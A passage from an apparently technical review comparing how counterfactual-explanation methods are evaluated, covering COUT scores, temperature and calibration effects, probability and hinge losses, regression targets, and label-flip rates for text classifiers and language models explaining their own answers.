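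| Method | MNIST, validity | MNIST, COUT | Fashion-MNIST, validity | Fashion-MNIST, COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 99.9% | 0.948 | 100% | 0.906 |
| ExpGAN | 99.7% | 0.927 | 99.8% | 0.858 |
| Adversarial attack | 99.8% | 0.471 | 100% | 0.251 |
| CEM | 46.9% | −0.253 | 62.0% | −0.080 |
| CVE | 23.1% | −0.557 | 14.5% | −0.363 |

The attack and C3LT have about the same validity rate, but the attack's COUT score is at most half of C3LT's. The attack probably spreads small changes over the whole image, so the first batches of pixels have little effect. Khorram and Li take this as evidence that validity alone can mislead, and here it clearly does. C3LT's lead over the other methods is less impressive, because its training rewards a high target probability and small, concentrated changes, which is roughly what COUT measures. The comparison also leaves out every image for which at least one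 method found no counterfactual.

Later results show that COUT depends heavily on the pair of classes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) reports COUT and flip rate for ImageNet photographs. One version of a rival method, ACE, turned zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) in 81% of cases with a COUT of −0.25, and Egyptian cats into Persian cats in 97% of cases with a COUT of 0.34. The paper's own method also had a negative COUT for zebras, −0.06 at a flip rate of 88%. A zebra's stripes cover its whole body, and a zebra that has lost half of them still looks like a zebra, so no method could score well on that pair by changing a few pixels. The low scores may therefore reflect the classes more than the methods.

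Farid and colleagues list COUT under validity, while *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes it as a measure of sparsity. COUT combines the two, so readers need the flip rate to tell whether a low value means that the counterfactuals failed to flip the prediction or that they flipped it only after many changes.

Published values can also conflict. Farid and colleagues report a COUT of 0.56 for the diffusion method DiME when it changes the apparent age of faces in CelebA-HQ photographs. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports a negative COUT for DiME on the same task, and uses it to argue that DiME's better results on other metrics don't make its images better. The two papers may have used different classifiers or settings, but a score that changes sign between papers is weak support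 for that argument.

### Why confidence depends on scaling

Dividing a model's logits by a temperature T changes its probabilities but not its highest-scoring class, so all of these measures depend on T. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/T)), which is 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2.

The table shows how this affects a comparison of the loan candidates. It gives their target confidence when the lender's model divides the same logits by three different temperatures.

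| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Candidate B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Candidate C | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Candidate D | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Mean confidence | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Mean gain | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The validity rate is the same in all three columns, but the mean gain almost halves from the first column to the last, and B overtakes C at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring class, so confidence in the target class approaches 1 for B and D and 0 for A and C. The mean confidence then approaches the targeted validity rate, 50%. As T grows, every candidate's confidence approaches one third, and the measure no longer distinguishes between them.

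Comparing two methods on the same model avoids most of this because the scale is the same for both, although the example of B and C shows that their ranking can still depend on it. Comparing models is riskier. If one method reaches a mean confidence of 0.9 on one network and 0.7 on another, the second network may be harder to explain, or its logits may just be smaller. Models can also differ in ways that aren't due to scale. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* kept a network's internal representation fixed and replaced only the final classifier layer, which changed the counterfactual results but left accuracy nearly the same. The mean confidence can't separate such an effect from a difference in scale.

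Changing the temperature is guaranteed to leave the predicted class unchanged only if the model predicts the class with the highest score. A lender who requires a probability of 0.8 would reject the applicant at 0.73 but accept them if a temperature change raised the probability to 0.88, even though the logits are the same. Under a threshold rule, rescaling the model therefore changes which counterfactuals are valid, unless the lender adjusts the threshold too.

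### What calibration can fix

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its probabilities imply. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the simplest fix, temperature scaling, which uses a single temperature for all classes and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Researchers choose the temperature that best fits labelled examples kept out of training.

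*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) fits a temperature for every classifier before comparing their counterfactuals, so that the confidence values are comparable. It uses 20,000 test images for the ImageNet models. Fitting a temperature is a sensible precaution, and anyone who compares target confidence across models without it should at least say so.

A single temperature can't correct every calibration error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, notes that overconfidence may vary by class or by region of the input space. Separate temperatures can then help, but they need more data and may overfit it. For two classes, the guide also describes Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by a number a and adds a bias b. The bias moves the decision boundary, so it can make a valid counterfactual invalid. For example,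 if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a counterfactual's logit of 0.3 becomes −0.2.

Calibration methods also tend to check the probability of the predicted class rather than the target class. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), for example, defines a model's confidence as the probability of the class it predicts, and groups test examples by that number to assess calibration. Candidate C's 0.46 is the probability of a class the model did not predict, so a good result on this check is little evidence that the 0.46 is calibrated.

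Another difficulty is that researchers calibrate on real examples, while counterfactuals are altered ones. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) addresses this for explanations that perturb the input. It divides the amount of perturbation into ten levels and fits a temperature for each, which makes the model's probabilities more reliable on altered inputs. COUT seems an obvious candidate for this method, since most of the images it feeds to the model are mixtures of the original and the counterfactual that resemble neither.

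The raw probability is the right number for describing what the lender's system will output, even if it is badly calibrated. But for an applicant to be right in taking 0.93 to mean that 93 in 100 people with the changed application would repay, the lender must first calibrate the model on applications like the changed one.

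## Measuring the distance to a desired probability

A method can keep raising its target confidence by pushing a counterfactual far past the point where the prediction changes. A probability loss avoids this by measuring how far the explained model's output is from a specified probability or range of probabilities. The loss is zero when the output equals that probability or falls within that range.

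Most of these losses began as parts of search procedures, and they differ mainly in where they reach zero. Until we return to the loan table below, we assume a model with two classes that predicts the desired class if its probability is above 0.5.

### Squared error with a growing weight

Wachter and colleagues search for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for x′ rather than its class, y′ is the desired score, d is the distance from the original input and λ is a weight. The squared term is zero only when the score equals y′. It is the same for an overshoot and a shortfall of equal size, and it is nine times as large for a miss of 0.30 as for a miss of 0.10.

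The full formula also maximises over λ. This requires the score to equal y′ exactly, since with any remaining gap the total grows without limit as λ increases. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ at one value of λ, raise λ, and repeat until the score is close enough to y′.

A small example shows why the weight has to grow. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.40 probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone at 0.5 or more. Each extra £1,000 of savings adds 0.01 to the probability and 1 to the distance. At a current probability of p, another £1,000 lowers the squared term by about 2λ(y′ − p) × 0.01. The search stops when that saving no longer exceeds the added distance of 1, which happens at a gap of

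y′ − p = 50/λ

Doubling λ halves the gap between the predicted probability and y′, but no finite λ closes it. With y′ = 0.5, the applicant reaches 0.45 at λ = 1,000 and 0.499 at λ = 50,000, and the lender refuses both times. With squared error, y′ therefore has to be set beyond the decision boundary for the counterfactual to cross it.

In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to give women of Pima heritage a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1, and asked what would have to differ for a woman to score 0.5, the decision boundary. The counterfactuals they print all score 0.51, a squared error of only 0.0001. That error doesn't show whether the predicted class changed, because a score of 0.51 changes the class only if the woman started below 0.5.

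### Distance to a range

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the single desired value with a set of values, usually an interval. Their loss is zero if the prediction is inside the interval and otherwise equals the absolute distance to the nearest end. They prefer the absolute distance to the squared one because it is easier to interpret, since a loss of 0.09 means the prediction is nine percentage points from the interval.

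In one example, a 22-year-old woman in a German credit dataset wants to borrow 5,951 over 48 months for a radio or television. The model gives her a 0.41 probability of being a good credit risk. The desired range is 0.5 to 1, so her application starts with a loss of 0.09. The search found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 (60%) reached the range and so had a loss of zero. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% also changed the amount.

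The other 54 missed the range, but the method, called MOC, kept them. MOC treats the loss as one of four objectives, along with the distance from the original input, the number of changed features and the distance to the nearest real example. It doesn't weight these against each other, and returns every candidate that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. A small change that reaches only 0.47 therefore stays on the list beside a larger change that reaches 0.55. Even the unchanged application cannot be beaten, since nothing else has a distance of zero.

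MOC can also penalise candidates that miss the range by more than a chosen amount, which makes them less likely to survive to the next round of the search. In the credit case, Dandl and colleagues penalised every candidate below 0.5, but two in five of the results were still below that threshold, so the user has to filter them out.

*counterfactuals*, whose R package includes MOC, presents a similar case with a stricter range. The customer starts at 0.382 and the request is for at least 0.6, so the initial loss is 0.218. The search again happened to find 82 counterfactuals, but only 40 reached the range. Some of the other 42 may have passed 0.5, which would change the model's prediction without meeting the request. The first three results listed cut the loan amount by 5,220, 5,626 and 6,245 and reach probabilities of 0.678, 0.682 and 0.704. All three have a loss of zero, so the loss does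 not reflect the third's higher probability.

Whether the desired range includes its endpoints can matter. In their benchmark, Dandl and colleagues exclude 0.5 from the upper range. A prediction of exactly 0.5 is then outside the range but at distance zero from it, so the loss is zero even though the counterfactual fails. Random forests that average the votes of a fixed number of trees sometimes return exactly 0.5.

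### Hinge losses with a margin

A hinge loss is flat at zero on one side of a chosen point and rises in a straight line on the other. Rasouli and Yu (2021), in *CARE*, use

max(0, q − p_t(x′))

where p_t(x′) is the target confidence and q is a level that the user chooses. This is the same function as the distance to the range from q to 1. Rasouli and Yu present q as a way to ask for a desired level of confidence, although their own experiments set it to 0.5, which asks for no margin at all.

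DiCE's hinge has a margin built in. Mothilal and colleagues apply it to the model's raw output, the logit, instead of the probability. When the desired class is 1, the loss is

max(0, 1 − logit)

and when the desired class is 0, the logit changes sign. The loss reaches zero at a logit of 1, which corresponds to a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

| Probability of the desired class | Logit | DiCE's hinge | Distance to the range 0.5 to 1 |
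|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 3.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.41 | −0.36 | 1.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.731 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |

A counterfactual with a target-class probability of 0.60 has already changed the prediction, but DiCE's hinge loss keeps penalizing it until the probability reaches about 0.73. With two classes, this threshold is the same as a required lead of τ = 1 in the constraints of Němeček and colleagues. The 0.73 depends on the scale of the logits, so a different temperature would change it.

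### The margin loss in Alibi

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, compare the original class with its strongest rival. Their loss is

max(p_c − p_r, −κ)

where p_c is the probability of the original class at the changed input and p_r is the highest probability among the other classes. The value falls as the rival gains on the original class and stops falling once the rival leads by κ. So κ is a required lead, measured in probabilities. With two classes it corresponds to a target confidence of (1 + κ)/2, so κ = 0.2 asks for 0.6.

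In this form the lowest value is −κ. The company Seldon distributes the method in its software library Alibi, where *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto* adds κ to the expression, making the lowest loss zero. The default κ is 0, which requires no lead.

The loss is untargeted, because any class can be the rival. If the user wants a particular class, a separate check in the code accepts a candidate only if its predicted class is on the user's list. This can leave the search with little guidance. Suppose an applicant wants Approve and the search has reached candidate A, which the model puts in Review. The loss is already zero, since Review leads Refuse, but the check rejects A. After a round without a success, the code multiplies the weight on the loss by ten, which has no effect when the loss is zero. Only the method's prototype term still guides the search to Approve, by pulling the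 input towards typical examples of that class.

The code also both raises and lowers the weight, whereas the procedure of Wachter and colleagues only raises it. Once a round has produced an acceptable counterfactual, the code lowers the weight and looks for a closer one.

A search can work without a probability loss. If the model is a black box, the search must estimate the loss's gradient by changing each feature slightly in both directions, which takes 1,568 model calls per step for an MNIST image. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore suggest dropping the loss and using the prototype term to guide the search. The search then calls the model only once per step, to check whether the class has changed.

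### How far each loss pushes

Mothilal and colleagues chose a hinge loss because absolute and squared error penalise the distance from the desired output of 1 or 0, whereas a valid counterfactual only has to be on the right side of the threshold. Driving the output towards 1 encourages large changes to the input, which are harder for a person to make.

The table shows how large the effect can be for the applicant with a 0.40 probability of repaying. It gives the probability at which the search stops and the extra savings needed to reach it, for two values of λ, the weight on the loss.

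| Loss | Stops at, λ = 200 | Stops at, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error from 0.5 | 0.40 (£0) | 0.45 (£5,000) |
| Squared error from 1 | 0.75 (£35,000) | 0.95 (£55,000) |
| Absolute error from 1 | 1.00 (£60,000) | 1.00 (£60,000) |
| Distance to the range 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 (£10,000) | 0.50 (£10,000) |
| Alibi's margin loss, κ = 0.2 | 0.60 (£20,000) | 0.60 (£20,000) |
| DiCE's hinge | 0.73 (£33,000) | 0.73 (£33,000) |
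| Hinge with q = 0.8 | 0.80 (£40,000) | 0.80 (£40,000) |

The complaint is correct for the two losses that have a target of 1. They require between £35,000 and £60,000 from the applicant when £10,000 would be enough. The problem is the target of 1, not the use of absolute or squared error. The distance to the range 0.5 to 1 is also an absolute error, and it requires only £10,000.

The empirical support for the hinge loss is thin. Mothilal and colleagues looked at sample counterfactuals and saw that continuous features, such as income, never went to their extreme values with this loss, which had been a problem with others such as absolute error. They do not report how often this happened.

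The reply to the complaint is that people may want a margin above the boundary. An applicant who aims for a probability of exactly 0.50 would be refused after saving £9,900 instead of £10,000. In this example, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes another £30,000 in savings. DiCE's hinge loss still penalises counterfactuals well past the boundary, so its designers evidently accept that some margin is worth having.

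With a hinge or a range, someone chooses the margin and can defend it, while with squared error from 1 the margin depends on λ. In the table, raising λ from 200 to 1,000 nearly doubles the margin under squared error, and few applicants would know why.

### Three classes

In the loan table, the applicant wants a three-class model to predict Approve. The next table gives scores for the four candidates. DiCE's hinge loss assumes two classes, so the table combines the other two classes into one. The last column is the class margin, which is the target's score minus the highest score among the other classes, computed here from probabilities instead of logits.

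| Candidate | Predicted class | Distance to 0.5–1 | Squared error from 1 | DiCE's hinge | Alibi's loss, κ = 0 | Class margin for Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Review | 0.30 | 0.64 | 2.39 | 0 | −0.22 |
| B | Approve | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.36 | 0 | 0.07 |
| C | Refuse | 0.04 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| D | Approve | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

The first three losses all rank C, which the model classifies as refused, ahead of B, which it classifies as approved. Alibi's loss correctly penalizes C but accepts A, which the model classifies as a review. Only the class margin has the right sign for all four.

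The distance to the range gives B a loss of 0.09 even though B is approved, because 0.5 is the boundary only when there are two classes. B's probability of 0.41 is enough for approval because the other two classes split the rest. The woman in the German credit case had the same probability and loss, but she was classified as a bad credit risk.

No cut-off on the target's probability can separate B from C, because any cut-off low enough to accept B at 0.41 also accepts C at 0.46. A hinge on the class margin does separate them. With no required lead, max(0, −margin) gives 0.22 for A, 0 for B, 0.06 for C and 0 for D.

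A range that starts above 0.5 still never accepts the wrong class. In an example with three species of iris, the *counterfactuals* package starts from a flower with a 0.3 probability of being versicolor, and the desired probability is set to at least 0.6. However, such a range rejects some counterfactuals that get the desired prediction. The package's version of WhatIf, a method that looks up the nearest known case with the desired prediction, would skip a past applicant with B's probabilities if the user asked for 0.5 or more.

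If the lender approves anyone whose Approve probability is at least 0.8, whatever the other two probabilities are, then the range 0.8 to 1 matches this threshold rule exactly, and only D succeeds.

### Models that predict a number

A model that predicts house prices outputs a number, not a class. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, point out that arbitrarily small changes to the input can change such an output. The untargeted criterion, which accepts any change in the prediction, is then almost useless, because an extra square centimetre of floor could satisfy it. A target range solves this by setting how much the prediction must change.

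The range can exclude a band around the original prediction. *ComplAI* (2022) sets the width of the band to a chosen number of standard deviations of the quantity the model predicts. In its example, the model predicts a price of $10,000 and the band extends $1,000 either way, so any prediction below $9,000 or above $11,000 counts as a counterfactual. Excluding a band in this way is the closest equivalent of untargeted validity. A user who only cares about higher prices can also exclude predictions below $9,000.

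More often the range is a target. Rasouli and Yu divide the house prices in a Boston dataset into four intervals at the quartiles and ask for a prediction in a neighbouring interval. A house just below a boundary needs far less change to succeed than one at the far end of the same interval. In an example from *counterfactuals*, a person's predicted blood retinol level is 342.92 ng/ml and the target is at least 500. The loss starts at 157.08 ng/ml, and raising the person's beta-carotene level alone brings it to zero. The loss has the units of the prediction, so a loss in ng/ml can't be averaged with or compared to a loss on probabilities.

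A single target value can have odd results. When Wachter and colleagues asked what would give five law students an average predicted grade, two of the students were already predicted to do better than average, so their counterfactuals lowered their entrance exam scores, from 39 to 34 and from 48 to 32.4. These counterfactuals answer the question but are useless as advice. If the target had been the range "average or better", both students would have met it without any change.

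Spooner and colleagues object to thresholds in regression because a small change to the threshold can produce a very different counterfactual. Suppose a model values a house at £300,000. Adding 5 square metres raises this to £318,000, and adding 30 raises it to £322,000. If the value must rise by at least £15,000, the counterfactual is the 5-square-metre extension, but raising the threshold to £20,000 changes it to the 30-square-metre one.

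They replace the threshold with a smooth score, which they call a potential:

ρ = z² exp(−z²), with z = (y − f(x)) / w

where y is the new prediction, f(x) the original one and w the change that the user wants. The score is zero if nothing changes, peaks when the prediction moves by exactly w, and falls again beyond that. Moving half as far as requested earns about half of the maximum, and moving twice as far earns a fifth. For the house, w = £20,000 gives the small extension a score of 0.360 and the large one 0.361, so even a slight preference for smaller changes selects the small extension. The user still has to choose w, but a modest error in w no longer turns a near miss into a failure.

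I think the objection is much weaker when a real cut-off exists. A lender's threshold or a medical guideline makes 19 and 21 different, and smoothing should not hide that difference. The brittleness matters when the threshold is only someone's guess at what counts as a noticeable change.

In a test on New York taxi trips, Spooner and colleagues took a 0.41 km trip and asked what would lengthen its predicted duration by a given percentage.

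| Requested change | Features allowed to change | Change reached |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | 3 | +10.1% |
| +20% | 1 | +19.6% |
| +20% | 4 | +20.9% |
| +50% | 3 | +50.0% |
| +100% | 3 | +56.7% |
| +100% | no limit | +57.9% |

A pass-or-fail test for "at least 20% longer" would fail the second row and pass the third, though their results are nearly the same. A pass-or-fail test would also fail both attempts at 100% without showing that they got a little over halfway. A brute-force search confirmed that some of the requests were impossible within the permitted changes, so failures on those requests are due to the model, not the search.

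Users can also ask for a counterfactual that gives a classifier's prediction a particular probability. Spooner and colleagues took people under 30 whom a model gave at least a 90% probability of having a high income, and asked what changes would lower that probability to 50%, where the model favours neither class. Neither pass-or-fail criterion can check whether a counterfactual meets that request.

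### Reporting a search loss as a measure

A search loss only has to steer the search in a useful direction, but a reported loss has to make sense to readers who know nothing about the search. Mothilal and colleagues use a hinge loss on the logit for the search in DiCE, but their validity rate counts every distinct counterfactual with a probability above 0.5. A counterfactual with a probability of 0.60 therefore has a search loss of 0.59 and still counts as a full success.

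Rasouli and Yu report the loss itself, as the mean shortfall from a probability of 0.5. They used three methods to generate counterfactuals for 500 people from each of three datasets. CFPrototype is Van Looveren and Klaise's method.

| Dataset | DiCE | CFPrototype | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Credit card default | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

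CARE's search minimises exactly this number, which would normally be a reason to distrust the comparison. It matters less here because a DiCE search that reached its own goal of 0.73 would also score zero. Since a shortfall from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5, DiCE's mean of 0.17 on Adult implies that at least about a third of its counterfactuals failed to reach 0.5.

Mothilal and colleagues themselves found that nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on Adult. Rasouli and Yu's result may differ partly because they gave closeness twice the weight, which keeps counterfactuals nearer to the original class. The two studies also explained different networks.

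A mean loss above zero does not determine the validity rate, and neither does a mean confidence. Suppose one method returns ten counterfactuals that all reach a probability of only 0.49, and another returns nine that succeed and one that reaches only 0.40. Both methods have a mean loss of 0.01, but their validity rates are 0% and 90%.

It is more useful to report the validity rate and the mean loss over the failures alone, which is 0.01 for the first method and 0.10 for the second. Failures at 0.49 may need only a slightly larger weight on the loss. Failures far from the range suggest that the search is stuck, or that no permitted change would succeed.

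## Label flips in text classifiers and language models

Researchers who explain text classifiers usually report a label flip rate, the fraction of edited texts that get a new label. For a film review, the edit might replace "dull" with "gripping" and change the label from negative to positive. Papers differ on whether the new label must differ from the model's original prediction or from the label a person assigned.

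### The model's earlier prediction or the human label

If the reference is the model's own earlier prediction, the flip rate is the untargeted validity rate. The alternative compares the prediction for the edited text x′_i with the human label y_i of the original:

(1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x′_i) ≠ y_i]

Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023) use this version in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*. Their method replaces up to three influential words in a text with antonyms.

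The two versions give different results only when the classifier misclassifies the original text. Suppose a person labels the sentence "I went in expecting to hate it and could not have been more wrong" as positive, but the classifier predicts negative.

| Version of the sentence | Prediction | Flip from the earlier prediction? | Flip from the human label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Negative | No | Yes |
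| "hate" becomes "love" | Negative | No | Yes |
| "could not have been more wrong" becomes "loved every minute" | Positive | Yes | No |

If flips are measured against the human label, a misclassified text counts as a flip even when it is unchanged, and an edit that corrects the prediction counts as a failure. A method that returns every text unchanged would therefore have a flip rate equal to the classifier's error rate. The BERT classifiers that Song and colleagues trained on four kinds of Amazon reviews were right on 75% to 81% of test reviews, so returning those reviews unchanged would give flip rates of 19% to 25%. Single-word edits had flip rates below 10% on the same four datasets, so Song and colleagues probably measured the rate on training reviews, where a classifier makes fewer mistakes.

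The human label makes more sense when the edited texts are meant to be training data. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations, which have to flip the model's prediction, from new training examples, which have to flip the true label. In the table, replacing "hate" with "love" is useless as an explanation but gives a good training example, because the new sentence really is negative.

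### iFlip: revising until the label changes

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduce a method called iFlip, in which a language model writes the counterfactual and revises it if it fails. The steps are:

1. The explained model predicts a label for the original text, and the method sets a different target label.
2. The language model edits the text to reach the target.
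3. The explained model classifies the edited text. If it predicts the target, the loop stops and returns the text.
4. Otherwise the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

The feedback can be the explained model's confidence in its current prediction, a list of the words that influenced the prediction most, or written criticism from the language model itself.

The explained model in the main experiment is BERT, fine-tuned separately on each of three datasets. IMDb contains film reviews with two labels, and AG News contains news items with four topics. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, labelled by whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, the language model that writes the counterfactual edits one sentence of the pair. The table gives flip rates in per cent, relative to BERT's own earlier prediction,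 for the smallest and largest of the three language models used.

| Writer and method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, CGG | 88.5 | 51.0 | 16.9 | 25.3 |
| OLMo2-7B, FIZLE | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| OLMo2-7B, Causal What-Ifs | 89.0 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| OLMo2-7B, iFlip with written feedback | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B, CGG | 88.7 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
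| LLaMA3.3-70B, FIZLE | 92.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B, Causal What-Ifs | 92.2 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B, iFlip with written feedback | 99.6 | 90.0 | 56.6 | 68.0 |

FIZLE prompts for a minimal edit, and CGG adds a list of important words to the prompt. Each method makes one attempt. Causal What-Ifs revises its texts without feedback from the explained model and continues revising after a success.

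iFlip's lead is large, but with the third writer, Qwen3-32B, it depends on the feedback. When Qwen edited SNLI premises, confidence and all four kinds of word list gave flip rates of 44% to 47%, below the 48.2% of Causal What-Ifs.

The flip rate also counts any change of label, whereas the loop's stopping test requires the target label. A news item that ends its last round in a third topic counts as a flip even though it missed the target. The AG News and SNLI figures may therefore overstate how often iFlip reaches its target.

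Much of the gain seems to come from checking and retrying rather than from the feedback. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested this with OLMo2-7B.

| Version of the loop | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Randomly chosen words as feedback | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Written feedback | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |
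| Written feedback, no stop at the first success | 98.0 | 54.8 | 38.7 | 54.6 |

Even without feedback, the loop beats every baseline in the first table that used the same writer. Random words worked better as feedback than written criticism on AG News and SNLI premises. Wang, Wang and Feldhus conclude that feedback generally helps. This is fair as an average, but the random-word results suggest that the content of the feedback matters less than one would hope. Stopping at the first label flip matters far more, because later revisions often undo it.

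### Who decides whether the label flipped

A counterfactual explanation is a claim about the explained model, so the label flip has to be tested on that model. Another classifier can give a very different result. Wang, Wang and Feldhus reclassified the texts they had generated for BERT with RoBERTa, a closely related model. These are the flip rates for texts by LLaMA3.3-70B.

| Method | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa | SNLI premise, BERT | SNLI premise, RoBERTa |
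|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 41.6 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 75.9 |
| iFlip with written feedback | 90.0 | 78.2 | 56.6 | 62.4 |

On SNLI premises, iFlip is 16 points ahead when BERT classifies the texts and 13 points behind when RoBERTa classifies the same texts. The RoBERTa columns are therefore not useful for explaining BERT.

When counterfactuals are used as training data, their true label must flip, so the best judge is the one that agrees most with people. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested which automatic judges agree most. Five language models wrote counterfactuals for AG News, SNLI and SST2 (short film reviews), using FIZLE and a similar method, FLARE. Fifteen models then judged whether each counterfactual's label had flipped from the human label. Ninety native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 counterfactuals for each combination of writing model, method and dataset, with at least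 two people per text.

The next table covers texts that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with FIZLE. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues publish differences rather than rates, and describe each difference as the judge's rate minus the human rate. It must be the human rate minus the judge's, because the SNLI rates would otherwise exceed 100%.

| Judge | AG News | SST2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
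| Qwen2.5-7B, the writer itself | 59.6 | 85.8 | 55.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the dataset | 35.4 | 85.0 | 66.4 |
| Phi4-14B, unrelated to the writer | 60.8 | 86.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Large, unrelated to the writer | 31.4 | 84.0 | 61.8 |

All four automatic judges found too few flips on AG News and SNLI and too many on SST2. Across the whole experiment, unrelated models without fine-tuning on the dataset were closest to human judgments 2.17 times as often as they were furthest from them. For BERT and RoBERTa, the unrelated models with fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.54. Yet BERT and RoBERTa classified ordinary news items best, scoring about 95 out of 100 against about 80 for Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large, so skill on ordinary texts evidently doesn't carry over to edited ones.

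Even the best judge differed from human annotators by 22.78 points on average. Some of that gap may come from mistakes by the annotators. They found a label flip in all 450 SNLI texts, across five writers and two methods, although agreement between annotators over the whole study was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. If so, the gap overstates the judges' errors, at least on SNLI.

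### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can write counterfactuals for its own answers and also be used to test them. The researcher asks the model a question, asks it to edit the question so that its answer would change, and then gives it the edited question to see whether the answer changes.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven models and six datasets. They drew the target at random from the other classes. For school maths problems, they set the target by adding a random number from 1 to 10 to the model's own answer. The table gives targeted validity in per cent for five of the models, when the final answer came from a fresh conversation.

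| Model | Yes/no decisions about people | Income above $50,000 | Financial tweets | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33 | 6 | 65 | 42 | 61 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 90 | 67 | 88 | 94 | 87 | 13 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 84 | 53 | 82 | 98 | 84 | 0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 84 | 100 | 75 | 99 | 23 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 84 | 34 | 77 | 92 | 72 | 3 |

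The maths results are low partly because the target is so narrow. In one example, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans and weighs 16 pounds after several additions, and the model gave the correct answer. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed the 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. The edit passes the untargeted test because the model's answer changed, but it fails the targeted test because that answer was not 25.

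Validity on the maths problems rises from 0% to 86% for Mistral-Small and from 6% to 85% for Gemma-2 27B if the earlier exchange stays in the conversation. That exchange contains the number the model was supposed to reach, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. A validity rate measured this way is weak evidence of how the model behaves on a new question, so a fresh conversation is the better test.

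In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, the larger model produces valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons within a model family, including all six for Llama. This contradicts their statement that smaller models tend to produce them more often.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also found that larger models have higher flip rates. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on a two-class version of the sentence-pair task. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, but most of the gain was among the smaller models. With the plainest prompt, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 3% for the 1B Llama model to 80% for the 8B model, but only to 82% for the 70B model. The 3% rate may not reflect poor editing, since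 a model that answers "positive" to nearly everything will rarely flip.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those, which usually kept the edits closer to the original text. They report that this made flips less frequent, but the average flip rate over their 20 combinations of model and dataset is 63%, against 62% for the plain prompt. The three largest Qwen models did produce fewer flips on both datasets, and the 72B model's flip rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%.

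### Asking for the smallest edit

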